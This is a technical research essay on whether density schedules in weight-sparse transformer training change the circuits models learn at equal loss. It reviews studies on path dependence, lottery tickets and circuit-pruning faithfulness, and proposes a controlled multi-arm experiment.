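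At least for attention, a dense phase doesn't make complicated circuits permanent, even when it lasts for all of pretraining, as it did for these models. Either the dense models already contained simple circuits among many redundant connections, or the extra training let them build new ones. We can't tell which, because Draye and colleagues did not track individual features from one model to the other. They encouraged the sparse model to give the same outputs as the original, but that doesn't require the same internal features.

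One exception is a task where GPT-2 completes a year with a later one. The sparse model needed fewer heads than the dense model when Draye and colleagues ranked components separately for each prompt, but more when they averaged the rankings over the whole task. They suggest that the sparse model uses different circuits for different versions of the task. If so, it could be harder to understand for someone who wants a single explanation of how the model compares years. Gao and colleagues prune for a whole task at once, so their circuit sizes would include this kind of variation.

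Draye and colleagues tied the pressure toward sparsity to the loss, raising it while the loss was below a target and lowering it when the loss rose above the target. When OLMo's loss jumped about 100,000 steps into the run, the pressure fell automatically and the model recovered. A linear or cubic density ramp keeps removing weights at the planned rate whether or not the model has recovered from earlier cuts. Adjusting the pace to the loss could therefore avoid some of the damage from a fast anneal, but Draye and colleagues did not compare their method with a fixed schedule. Their method also closes attention gates for individual inputs, which is much easier to reverse than removing a weight for every input.

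Their paper also includes a small example of attention that is sparse throughout training. They trained two four-layer transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with a constant penalty on connections, and both learned to predict the sums. In the sparse model, the first layer found the digits to add and the second found the carry when needed, while the ordinary model spread information across many positions. A readable circuit can therefore form without a dense phase, at least on a very simple task. Comparing the two routes by applying the post-training method to the ordinary addition model would take little compute, but the paper reports post-training only for the language models.

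## Can networks with the same loss compute in different ways because of their training path?

A density schedule can change a model's circuits at equal loss only if more than one set of circuits can reach that loss and the training path affects which set the model learns. The first condition seems to hold quite widely. There is less evidence for the second, called path dependence.

Trained networks can also differ for reasons unrelated to a schedule. The random seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples, and hyperparameters such as width can change the solution too. A density schedule instead changes the order in which training imposes its constraints. Evidence about seeds and hyperparameters can therefore show that several solutions exist, but not that a schedule affects which one training reaches.

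### Where a network could keep a record of its past

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists three ways training history can persist: through the optimizer's running averages, the order of the examples, and the path of the weights. According to the paper, researchers have no agreed test for separating these effects.

With the settings Gao and colleagues used, though, gradients more than 100 steps old make up less than 1% of either of AdamW's averages, so the optimizer almost certainly holds no information about a dense phase that ended thousands of steps earlier. An experimenter can also give every run the same examples in the same order. Weights that masking has set to zero hold no information about their earlier values.

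Suppose two runs followed different density schedules but now have the same density and learning rate. After a few hundred more steps, they differ almost only in the values and positions of their nonzero weights. Whether the schedule matters then depends on whether the rest of training erases that difference.

### Equal performance, different circuits

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct recent evidence that equally good networks can have different circuits. They ran a network on one input while replacing the activations of a few components with those from a second input. If the output switched to the answer for the second input, those components carried the relevant information. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of components needed to switch the output more often than a chosen threshold.

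They first applied this to 30 recurrent networks that track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. With a threshold of 90%, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

He and colleagues then tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random seed. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a coat to" with the right name. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. In each model, they tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential attention heads. At their main threshold, GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five each needed two. At a stricter threshold of 95%, some of those five needed two heads and others three.

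The seeds therefore agree at one threshold and disagree at another, which suggests the disagreement is modest. At the stricter threshold, a pair of heads counts as a complete circuit if it succeeds 95.1% of the time but not if it succeeds 94.9% of the time. Circuit size can also change within a run. In one language model, it went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training. GPT-2 small differs more clearly from the other models, but it was also trained with a different recipe, so the seed may not be the reason.

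All of these models are dense, and heads are a much coarser unit than the edges of a weight-sparse circuit. With so few heads involved, circuit size can't vary much. A weight-sparse model might show more variation because its edges offer many more ways to build the same circuit, or less because the limit on connections rules out most of them.

An older example from toy networks suggests that the difference can go beyond size to the algorithm itself. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), transformers learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some used a "Clock" algorithm, which places the two numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Others used a "Pizza" algorithm, which works from the average of the two points. The algorithm a network learned changed sharply with its width and the strength of its attention. Because these are hyperparameters, the result shows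 that a task can have several solutions, but not that the training path selects one.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), found that a Clock model and a Pizza model both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. On this account, the two models share one abstract algorithm and differ in the details.

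Those details still matter for interpretability. Two implementations of the same algorithm can have different numbers of edges, and one can be much easier to read. A schedule could therefore leave a model's general strategy unchanged but greatly change the circuit a researcher has to trace.

### How early does training settle on an outcome?

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, developed a way to find out when a network's history starts to determine its final weights. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order and with different random changes to the images. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions and measured the error E of each mixture:

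barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − [E(W₁) + E(W₂)] / 2

Here α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, so no network on the straight line between their weights is much worse than they are. Frankle and colleagues called the original network stable at step k if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

Except for one very small network, none of the image classifiers tested was stable at the start of training. Halfway between the two copies, error rose to the level of random guessing. But VGG-16 became stable after 1.5% of training, ResNet-20 after 3%, Inception-v3 after 16% and ResNet-50 after 20%. After those points, the order of the remaining examples did not affect which connected region the network ended in.

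If transformers settle into a region of solutions on a similar timetable, a model whose density is annealed linearly over the first half of training would still have a density between 60% and 97% when it settles. A model trained sparse from the start would settle at its target density, with a thousandth of its possible connections. The two models would therefore settle under very different constraints.

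However, a network that is stable to the order of examples may not be stable to losing 99.9% of its weights. The end of a density ramp is a much larger disturbance than a reshuffled dataset, and could easily push a network out of the region it had settled in. Two networks separated by a barrier may also compute the same thing. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the computation unchanged but moves the weights to different places in the matrix, which could create a barrier.

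The results for sparse networks are more relevant to the question about schedules. Frankle and colleagues also applied the lottery ticket procedure, resetting the surviving weights to their values at step k before retraining. At the highest sparsities they focused on, these subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable. VGG-16 with 1.5% of its weights remaining became stable when those weights were reset to their values 1.6% of the way through training. ResNet-20 with 16.8% remaining became stable when reset to 0.8% of the way through. Below 1.2% density, the VGG-16 subnetworks never matched the full network, so the experiments include no successful networks at 0.1% density.

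By contrast, subnetworks with randomly chosen masks at the same densities were unstable from every starting point, again except in the very small network. Sparse-from-start training with a fixed mask might therefore produce circuits that vary more from run to run than annealed ones, even if their average size is the same. A mask that can change might reduce this variation, but the experiments did not include one.

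### What a sparse network inherits from a dense one

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) found that pruned networks trained well from their original starting weights but badly from new random ones. This suggested that some starting weights were special, but later work offered a different explanation, more closely related to path dependence.

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues argued in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020) that a lottery ticket succeeds because it relearns the pruned network's solution. They gradually pruned ResNet-50 to 80% sparsity, then trained new networks with its mask fixed. Some started from the dense network's weights at step 2,000, about the sixth pass through the data, and others from random weights. The table compares both with the pruned network, which was 75.6% accurate. The last row covers networks trained and pruned separately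 from different seeds.

| Sparse network | Accuracy | Predictions that differ from the pruned network's |
|---|---|---|
| Same mask, early weights from the dense run | 75.7% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, random starting weights | 71.2% | 20.3% |
| Separately trained and pruned | 75.7% | 16.2% |

The first and last rows are the useful comparison because their networks are equally accurate and equally sparse. Networks that shared a history with the pruned network disagreed with it on 9.4% of images, while those with a separate history disagreed on 16.2%. The mask alone can't explain this difference, because networks with the same mask but random starting weights disagreed even more. Part of that disagreement is due to their lower accuracy.

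After training, the networks with random starts were also more than five times as far from the pruned network in weight space as the lottery tickets were. Unlike the tickets, they were separated from it by a loss barrier. A short period of dense training and a mask from the full run were apparently enough to bring a sparse network back to the same region as the pruned network.

This is good evidence that a sparse network can inherit something from a dense one at equal performance. But Evci and colleagues compared predictions, not circuits, and the share of weights their networks kept was 200 times that of the sparsest weight-sparse transformers. Their lottery tickets also had a fixed mask, so they couldn't move to different connections. Top-k masking lets a weight-sparse transformer change its connections, which gives it more opportunity to lose what it inherited.

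An earlier paper, *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019), examined why a network with a fixed mask and a random start does so much worse. In a sparse ResNet-50, the training loss fell all the way along a straight line from the random starting weights to the pruned solution. Training from those weights still reached a worse solution, and on the straight line from there to the pruned solution, the loss rose as high as that of an untrained network.

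They then searched for curved paths between the two solutions. They found none with steadily falling loss when the path could use only the connections in the mask, but consistently found much better ones when it could use every connection. They acknowledged that a more complicated sparse path might still exist. They suggested that extra connections may help a network escape poor solutions, which would give gradual pruning an advantage unrelated to special starting weights.

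Top-k training falls between these two cases, because a zeroed weight can return, but only in a single large update. Once density has fallen, training can't follow a path through dense networks that needs thousands of small steps. Sparse-from-start training could therefore plausibly miss some solutions that annealing can reach. In these experiments, the solutions it missed had a lower loss, but nothing suggests they had simpler circuits.

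### Changing the constraints early in training

The closest existing experiment to a density schedule changes a temporary constraint instead of the number of weights. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) studies BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This structure normally appears quite suddenly, and loss drops steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

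Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure by adding a penalty to the loss whenever heads attended to grammatically related words. They kept the penalty throughout some runs and removed it after a set number of steps in others. They also tried rewarding the structure. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs for which the model preferred the grammatical version.

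| Treatment of grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Brief suppression slightly improved the loss and made the structure appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty was gone. Longer suppression had the opposite effect, and when it lasted long enough, grammatical attention no longer rose suddenly even after the penalty was removed.

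At around 6,000 steps, models under suppression began to learn another strategy. Chen and colleagues believe the two strategies compete, and that a model that has fully adopted the alternative can't make the usual switch to grammatical attention. Removing the penalty during the shift to the alternative gave worse models than removing it before or after.

This is path dependence in a transformer, because the runs had the same architecture, data and final objective but developed different attention patterns. It suggests how a density schedule might have a similar effect. A dense model might first learn a strategy that needs many connections, while a sparse model would have to start with one that needs fewer. Whichever strategy the model learned first could then prevent the other from forming.

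But the experiment provides little evidence about networks with equal loss. Models that never developed the structure had a significantly higher loss than the baseline. The models with brief suppression came closest to equal loss, but their advantage was no longer significant after longer training, as one would expect if different routes eventually converge. Chen and colleagues also removed their constraint after a while, whereas a density schedule tightens its constraint and keeps it. A strategy that needs many connections might be hard to displace in a model that remains dense, but it can't survive unchanged when the schedule removes 99.9% of the weights.

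The order of the training examples can have an even larger effect. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible inputs. With two different fixed orders, the networks reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen inputs after 487 and 659 passes through the data. With the usual shuffling, accuracy was still 0.30% after 5,000 passes. The successful model represented numbers as waves whose fundamental frequency matched the structure of the ordering for every seed tested.

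In this case the finished mechanism reflects the order of training, and the random seed seems to make little difference to it. However, the shuffled network never learned the task, so the main comparison is between a network that succeeded and one that failed. LeDoux's preprint also covers only one arithmetic task and varies the data, not a constraint on the weights. Comparing the two orderings that succeeded would better address the question here.

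### Signs that different runs converge

The schedule would matter less if training tended to find the same circuits regardless of the path it took. Interpretability researchers rarely check this. *Position* (2026), which argues for more study of training dynamics, points out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it also exists in a larger model, a different seed or an earlier checkpoint. One exception it cites is a 2025 study by Rivière and Trott, who found that the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart were in different layers in different seeds.

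At a larger scale, runs can look very similar. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped tokens by how sensitive each attention head was to them, and tracked the map through training. The maps for four seeds had the same overall shape, including a "fin" of spacing tokens. They also differed in ways the researchers couldn't explain, because they had studied only one seed closely.

The same behavior can also recur across training runs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine runs of a language model with 160 million parameters, three with different random seeds, three with different data orders and three with different starting weights. In all nine, accuracy on a task involving a repeated name fell below chance at one stage of training, to an average of 27.7%. Replacing the second occurrence of the name improved performance in every run. The size of the dip varied a lot, with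 accuracy falling to 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another.

These studies make it less likely that a schedule would completely reorganize a model. They don't rule out a twofold difference in circuit size, because maps of tokens and dips in accuracy don't measure the number of connections. The networks were also dense throughout training.

Gao and colleagues provide the only comparison of this kind that includes weight-sparse models. They measured the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens and found them strongly correlated, about as strongly as the losses of dense models trained from different seeds. They call this preliminary evidence that the two kinds of model behave somewhat similarly.

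Most of this agreement could come from the text. The closing bracket of a short expression is easy for any competent model to predict, and the name of a new variable is hard. Suppose these differences in difficulty give the loss a standard deviation of 2 across tokens, and each model adds independent variation of its own with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between two models' losses would then be 4 / (4 + 0.25), or 0.94.

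The comparison with dense seeds doesn't help much either, because dense models with different seeds may not share a mechanism. Sparse and dense circuits differ about sixteen-fold in size at equal pretraining loss. If token losses can agree closely despite that difference, comparing them is unlikely to reveal a smaller difference between two schedules.

Networks can compute in different ways even when their outputs agree perfectly. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a simple feed-forward chain whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input, at a fixed delay, so no number of tests on those inputs and outputs could tell them apart. Recording one internal unit as well would give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials.

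Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit is better evidence for a shared mechanism. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that the model would lose track of nested brackets in very long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because the prediction came from the circuit, the shared failure is harder to explain by the difficulty of the text. The dense models may well use some form of averaging too, although they could also fail on long lists for another reason. Even if they do compute the same average, they could spread it over many more channels.

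## How reliably can a difference in circuits be measured?

Comparing two models' outputs reveals little about how the models compute them, so a schedule experiment has to measure the circuits themselves. Even a rough measurement can detect the sixteen-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models. Changing the schedule would probably have a much smaller effect, perhaps 20% or a factor of two, and the measurement method alone could produce a difference that large. Training and pruning more models reduces random error but not bias. For example, if one schedule leaves a model with more dead neurons or larger activations, the method might consistently underestimate the size of its circuits.

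### Circuits the model doesn't use

The independent replication of Gao and colleagues' work used three tasks on simple English stories. The model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, or a period or question mark to end a sentence. On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and by a smaller margin.

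The replication then tested whether task pruning finds circuits that the whole model uses. In one test, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule no model would have learned from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule with a task loss below 0.05. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The larger size of the nonsense circuit is somewhat reassuring, but ideally pruning would not have found one at all.

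Even circuits for real tasks could work differently from the full model. One attention head attended from the last word to the name in the full model, but attended equally to every word in the pruned model. The pruned circuit still worked because the values it kept were large only on names. In another circuit, a node that was positive for male names in the full model became negative for female names after pruning. Someone who studied only the pruned circuits would be wrong about how both components work in the full model.

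The clearest failure came from the task with two names. All the prompts used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly have used a method that works there. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the required task loss, and many of those found a circuit that failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

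If an experimenter prunes one model from each schedule only once, the result could easily look like a schedule effect when there is none. Pruning might find a general circuit in the first model and a shortcut in the second, and these could differ in size even if the two full models worked in exactly the same way. Pruning each model many times and testing the circuits on prompts that rule out the shortcut would expose the problem.

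The replication's conclusion is that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is. It leaves open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a more faithful pruning method. All 100 runs used the same pruning settings, so the failure rate could be lower with other settings.

A researcher working on parameter decomposition, a related way to break up a network, replied that switching off thousands of nodes changes a model in thousands of ways, and a search can choose which nodes to switch off so that the changes cancel and leave the right answer. The researcher suggested switching off random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to cause as much damage as possible. A circuit that depends on one particular combination of missing nodes would then fail. The adversary needs limits, such as using the same subset for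 a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

### Sufficient, necessary and still wrong

Gao and colleagues also tested their circuits by removing each circuit's few nodes from an otherwise intact model. This severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. For three circuits, they spent about a researcher-day each checking their descriptions of nodes by manually changing activations. Their correct prediction about very long lists is stronger evidence, because it concerned inputs outside the pruning task.

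Korznikov and colleagues report figures for the first two tests on their activation-sparse model. In one example, 11 neurons predicted the word "eat" with 95% of the full model's probability, and removing them reduced the probability to 20% of the full model's. But a circuit can pass both tests and still misrepresent the computation. The pronoun shortcut could use the same final nodes as the full model's method, so removing them would damage the model even though it doesn't use the shortcut.

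Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values the node takes on other inputs, and swaps activations that are supposed to mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully pass. They defend holding irrelevant nodes at their averages by arguing that an unnatural combination of activations should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. That is plausible for a random combination, but the nonsense circuit shows that a search can find combinations that help.

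The replication set irrelevant nodes to zero rather than to their averages, though, so the nonsense result doesn't refute their defense. It used zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, the simple pronoun task took about 100 nodes instead of about 10, and in hindsight those larger circuits may have been more faithful. The choice of replacement value changed circuit size about tenfold in this one task, far more than one would expect from the annealing schedule.

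Normalization also affects circuit size. Before a transformer makes its prediction, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning removes most contributions to the stream, so rescaling magnifies those that remain. If the stream shrinks to a tenth of its size, one node can have as much influence as ten equal nodes had before. When the replication kept the full model's scaling factors, the circuits became much larger. Their performance on same-gender prompts improved in one model but worsened in a smaller one, so keeping the original scale doesn't reliably make circuits faithful. Gao and colleagues also rescale the pruned model's final outputs to improve its calibration, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

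The annealing schedule could interact with these measurement problems. Suppose annealed models spread a signal over ten redundant nodes, while models trained sparse from the start use two. Normalization might let pruning reduce both to a single node, which would hide the difference. Running the nonsense task on models from each schedule would be a useful control. If one schedule gave smaller circuits on both real and nonsense tasks, its models would probably just be easier to prune.

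### Tuning the search

The measured circuit size also depends on how well the search works. When Gao and colleagues retuned the pruning settings for each model and task, results were usually poor at first but improved greatly by the end. A simpler method, which ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the task loss, found much larger circuits in the same models. The reported size is therefore the size of the smallest circuit the search found, and a smaller one may exist.

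Retuning for each model is fairer than using one setting throughout, which might favor one schedule, but it also gives the search many chances to find a small but unfaithful circuit. Even after tuning, pruning often leaves a few nodes with negligible effect, which the researchers removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. Three leftover nodes would make a 12-node circuit 25% larger, so experiments comparing schedules on circuits this small need either a better way to remove these nodes or enough repeated runs to average out their effect.

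### When the method decides the ranking

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* tests how much conclusions about circuits depend on the method. The researchers trained eight-layer transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They trained three seeds at each of five densities, from 100% down to 10%. Four of the nine tasks need a single proof rule and the other five combine rules, so the researchers knew in advance which skills each task required.

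The first test compared the attention heads in circuits from a dense model and from one with 25% of its weights. It took the ten heads with the most circuit connections in each model and measured the overlap between the two sets (heads in both, divided by heads in either). The overlap was 0.666, but many heads had tied scores and the code broke ties by the heads' position in the model, so it tended to pick the same heads in both. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.028. A separate method that scored individual weights had no ties at the cutoff and gave an overlap of 0.006, compared with 0.005 expected by chance.

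A second comparison is closer to a schedule experiment because its models had different training histories. They were first trained on single-rule tasks, combined-rule tasks or a curriculum containing both, and then all went through the same final stage of reinforcement learning on combined-rule tasks. The researchers measured circuit size as the share of available nodes in the circuit. They extracted a core circuit, which contains only attention outputs and MLP neurons, and a pruning graph, which includes more kinds of node and resembles the circuits from task pruning. A loss budget capped the pruning graph's task loss.

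| Circuit | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core circuit | Curriculum | Combined rules | Single rules |
| Pruning graph, loss budget of 0.04 | Combined rules | Single rules | Curriculum |
| Pruning graph, loss budget of 0.08 to 0.20 | Combined rules | Curriculum | Single rules |

The curriculum models had the smallest circuits by one method and the largest by another. Only 30% of the pruning graphs met the strictest target loss, 0.04, compared with 71% at 0.12. When no circuit met the target, the researchers used the one with the lowest loss, so the ranking at 0.04 comes mostly from circuits that missed the target. An experiment on annealing schedules would need to compare circuit sizes at several target losses and report how often pruning reached each one.

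Other choices mattered less. Repeating the core extraction changed the average share of nodes by no more than about 1 percentage point, and treating a head's queries and keys as one kind of node or two didn't change any ranking in the table. The query-key choice did change one ranking in a separate set of 12 models without reinforcement learning. Models at 10% density had circuits about 10% smaller than those at 75% density when queries and keys were merged, but almost the same size when they were kept separate. The two versions also used different batch sizes during fitting, so the merging may not be the whole explanation. Either way, a 10% difference in circuit size could disappear because of a minor choice in the analysis.

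Pruning can find circuits of similar size that contain different parts. The researchers repeated the extraction on a model at 25% density and compared the ten strongest groups of connections from each extraction. These overlapped by about 0.8, but chance would have given 0.75 to 0.77 because there were so few groups to choose from. The complete rankings agreed much better than chance, so the extractions did have something in common, though little of it was visible in the top-ten comparison.

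These problems may differ for much sparser models. At a budget of 0.12, the pruning graphs averaged about 42,000 nodes, while Gao and colleagues' best-known circuit has 12 nodes. The models with different training histories also differed greatly in accuracy, so the ranking wasn't made at equal loss.

### Measuring disentanglement

Activation kurtosis is attractive because it needs neither tasks nor pruning. It measures how often a channel is near zero with occasional large values:

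kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

A channel's kurtosis is the average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴, where x is the channel's activation, μ is its mean and σ is its standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a channel that is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. Gao and colleagues found that kurtosis in the residual stream rises as weights become sparser, and they treat this as evidence of better features.

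But kurtosis measures how rarely a channel is active, not how many features it represents. Suppose one channel represents a single feature that is present on 2% of tokens. Another represents two unrelated features, one as +1 and the other as −1, each present on a different 1% of tokens. The first channel has a kurtosis of 48 and the second has 50, so the channel that mixes features scores higher. A channel that represents only one feature, present on half of all tokens, scores 1, the lowest possible value. A schedule that taught the model rarer features could therefore raise kurtosis without separating features any better.

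Overlap between task circuits measures disentanglement more directly, but larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 10 nodes from 1,000 share 0.1 nodes on average, while two sets of 100 share 10. Any schedule that enlarged the circuits would seem to entangle them too, unless the experimenter compared their overlap with that of random circuits of the same size. Some overlap is also desirable. Two of Gao and colleagues' tasks differ only in whether the variable name changes between prompts, and a disentangled model should use much of the same circuit for both.

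The experiments on Lean proofs include a more direct test of separation. In one model at 25% density, the researchers removed the nodes that belonged to a combined-rule circuit but not to the circuits for its component rules. Accuracy on a task with nested "or" statements fell from 97.5% to 29.5%, while accuracy on the component tasks stayed at 100%. The unchanged accuracy is partly expected, because the single-rule circuits were chosen to work with everything else switched off. A stricter test would remove one task's circuit and measure the damage to unrelated tasks and to the pretraining loss, which the annealing schedule could plausibly affect.

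Gao and colleagues also count how many of a component's edges belong to the circuit being studied. In the quote circuit, the main components have 41 edges, of which 9 belong to the circuit. Their simplified bracket-counting circuit has 4 edges, but 283 others connect its channels to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task. But counting the edges outside a circuit doesn't show whether a component mixes unrelated features or supplies one clear feature to many parts of the model.

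The count also depends on how many components are alive. If two models have the same number of nonzero weights but half the neurons in one are dead, that model's remaining neurons will have about twice as many edges on average. A schedule could therefore change the count by killing neurons, even if the features were just as well separated.

### Can anyone describe the parts?

Legibility can be tested without first choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* does this one weight at a time. The researchers remove a weight and find the tokens whose predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short programs that try to describe where the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They score each description with two quantities:

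recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_¬f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

L₀ is the original loss, and L_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where the description applies, and L_¬f is the loss with the weight restored only where the description doesn't apply. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it where the description applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. A description passes if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the description applies to no more than half of all tokens.

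The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score on ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
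| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description that identifies their use, a range that matches none of these columns. The strictest figures are the safest for comparing models because they exclude descriptions that worked only by chance on one sample of text. The strictness of the test also changes the size of the effect. In the replication's pair of models, which share an architecture, the sparse one has 1.6 times as many describable weights on the original text but 6.4 times as many under the strictest test.

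Changing the language model that writes the descriptions moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models stayed in the same order. An experiment comparing schedules would therefore have to use the same describer throughout, and a small difference might still not hold with another describer. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does, and most refer to one or two nearby tokens. A weight that tracks whether the text is inside a string could therefore fail the test even if a person could easily understand it.

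The neuron-description test from Korznikov and colleagues is a better example of an equal-loss comparison. Their activation-sparse model far outscored two dense models, one with the same validation loss and one with the same width. The sparse model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the loss-matched dense model, so without the same-width model, a reader might have attributed the higher score to width. A comparison of annealing schedules could avoid this problem by using models with the same width and loss.

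The scores come from 100 neurons per model, with 20 test passages for each neuron. The 95% confidence interval is 0.82 to 0.91 for the sparse model and 0.55 to 0.65 for the loss-matched dense model, so sampling error can't explain the gap. But the intervals cover only the choice of neurons. Every model used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much a score would change if the same model were trained again with a different seed.

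### Which measures could detect a modest effect?

An experiment has about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the true difference is about 2.8 times its standard error. For the neuron-description score, testing 100 neurons per model would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.09, while detecting a gap of 0.03 would take about 900 neurons per model. The strictest weight-level rate for Gao and colleagues' model has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so two models measured with that precision would have to differ by nearly 7 points. Testing 5,000 weights in each model would lower the detectable difference to about 2 points. Both measures could detect a modest difference between a particular pair of models with a manageable amount of testing, but attributing the difference to the schedule would still require several training seeds.

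Circuit size could also work, but nobody has published how much it varies between seeds, which determines how many models the experiment needs. Suppose, for illustration, that the size of a task's circuit typically varies by a factor of 1.65 between seeds, independently for each of the 20 tasks. The experiment could then detect a difference of about 56% with one model per schedule, or about 22% with five. If some seeds give larger circuits on every task, adding tasks helps much less and the experiment needs more seeds. The calculation also assumes that any bias in pruning is the same for every schedule, which the nonsense task and tests on new kinds of prompt could help to check.

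Kurtosis could detect a small change precisely, but the change might have nothing to do with disentanglement. Counting the unused edges of a few hand-picked circuits is too selective to detect a modest effect, and comparing lists of the ten most important components is too sensitive to ties and chance. Removing one task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks is the most promising test of disentanglement, but it depends on pruning having found the right circuit.

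## What experiment would separate the schedule from everything that varies with it?

The proposed experiment would train many small language models to the same final density using different density schedules, then compare their circuits at equal loss. The results in the worked examples are invented.

A suitable base model has two layers and 3,072 residual channels, and trains on 1 billion tokens of simple stories. The public model *no_topk* has the same size and training length, but its density is 1%, whereas this experiment would go down to 0.2%. Each neuron would then keep about six inputs and six outputs on average, few enough for small circuits. Every arm (a group of runs that share a schedule) would have the same width, final density, training text and number of tokens.

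### Sixteen arms

| Route | Versions |
|---|---|
| Sparse from the start, fixed mask | One random mask per run |
| Sparse from the start, top-k masking | Its own learning-rate curve, or the curve from the 50% linear ramp |
| Abrupt cut | After 1%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of training |
| Linear ramp | Over the first 20%, 50% or 80% of training |
| Cubic ramp | Over the first 20%, 50% or 80% |
| Geometric ramp | Over the first 20%, 50% or 80% |

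Gao and colleagues did not test a model that is sparse from the start but trained with the annealed run's learning-rate curve. If this model does as well as one trained with the linear ramp, the benefit of annealing comes from the learning rate and not from the dense phase.

A fair test of a ramp needs two abrupt cuts for comparison, because no single cut matches both the ramp's average density and its time at the target density. A cut halfway through training reaches the target at the same time as the 50% linear ramp, but its average density over the run is about 50% instead of 25%. A cut after a quarter of training has the same average density as the ramp but spends 75% of the run at the target instead of 50%. If the ramp's circuits are smaller than those from both cuts, neither average density nor time at the target is a likely explanation. If their size falls between the two, lowering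 density gradually may have no effect of its own. For the 50% cubic ramp, the corresponding cuts are at 12.5% and 50% of training.

### Confounds and controls

| What varies with the schedule | Control |
|---|---|
| Best learning rate | Try five rates per arm on separate seeds and choose by loss, before measuring circuits |
| Steps at the final density | Compare each ramp with a cut at the step where it ends, and train some runs for longer |
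| Average density and nominal compute | Compare each ramp with a cut that has the same average density |
| Dead neurons | Count them, then narrow the comparison model to match |
| Tuning of the pruner | Use the same settings and number of attempts for every model |

The learning rate with the lowest loss may not give the smallest circuits, because the rate also determines how easily a zeroed weight can return. A few models trained at neighboring rates are therefore worth pruning too. If circuit size changes more between those rates than between schedules, a difference between schedules could just come from imperfect tuning of the learning rate.

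Nominal compute is the compute training would use if hardware could skip every zero. The actual compute per step should be similar in every arm, because Gao and colleagues found that the specialized code for skipping zeros didn't suit their training method.

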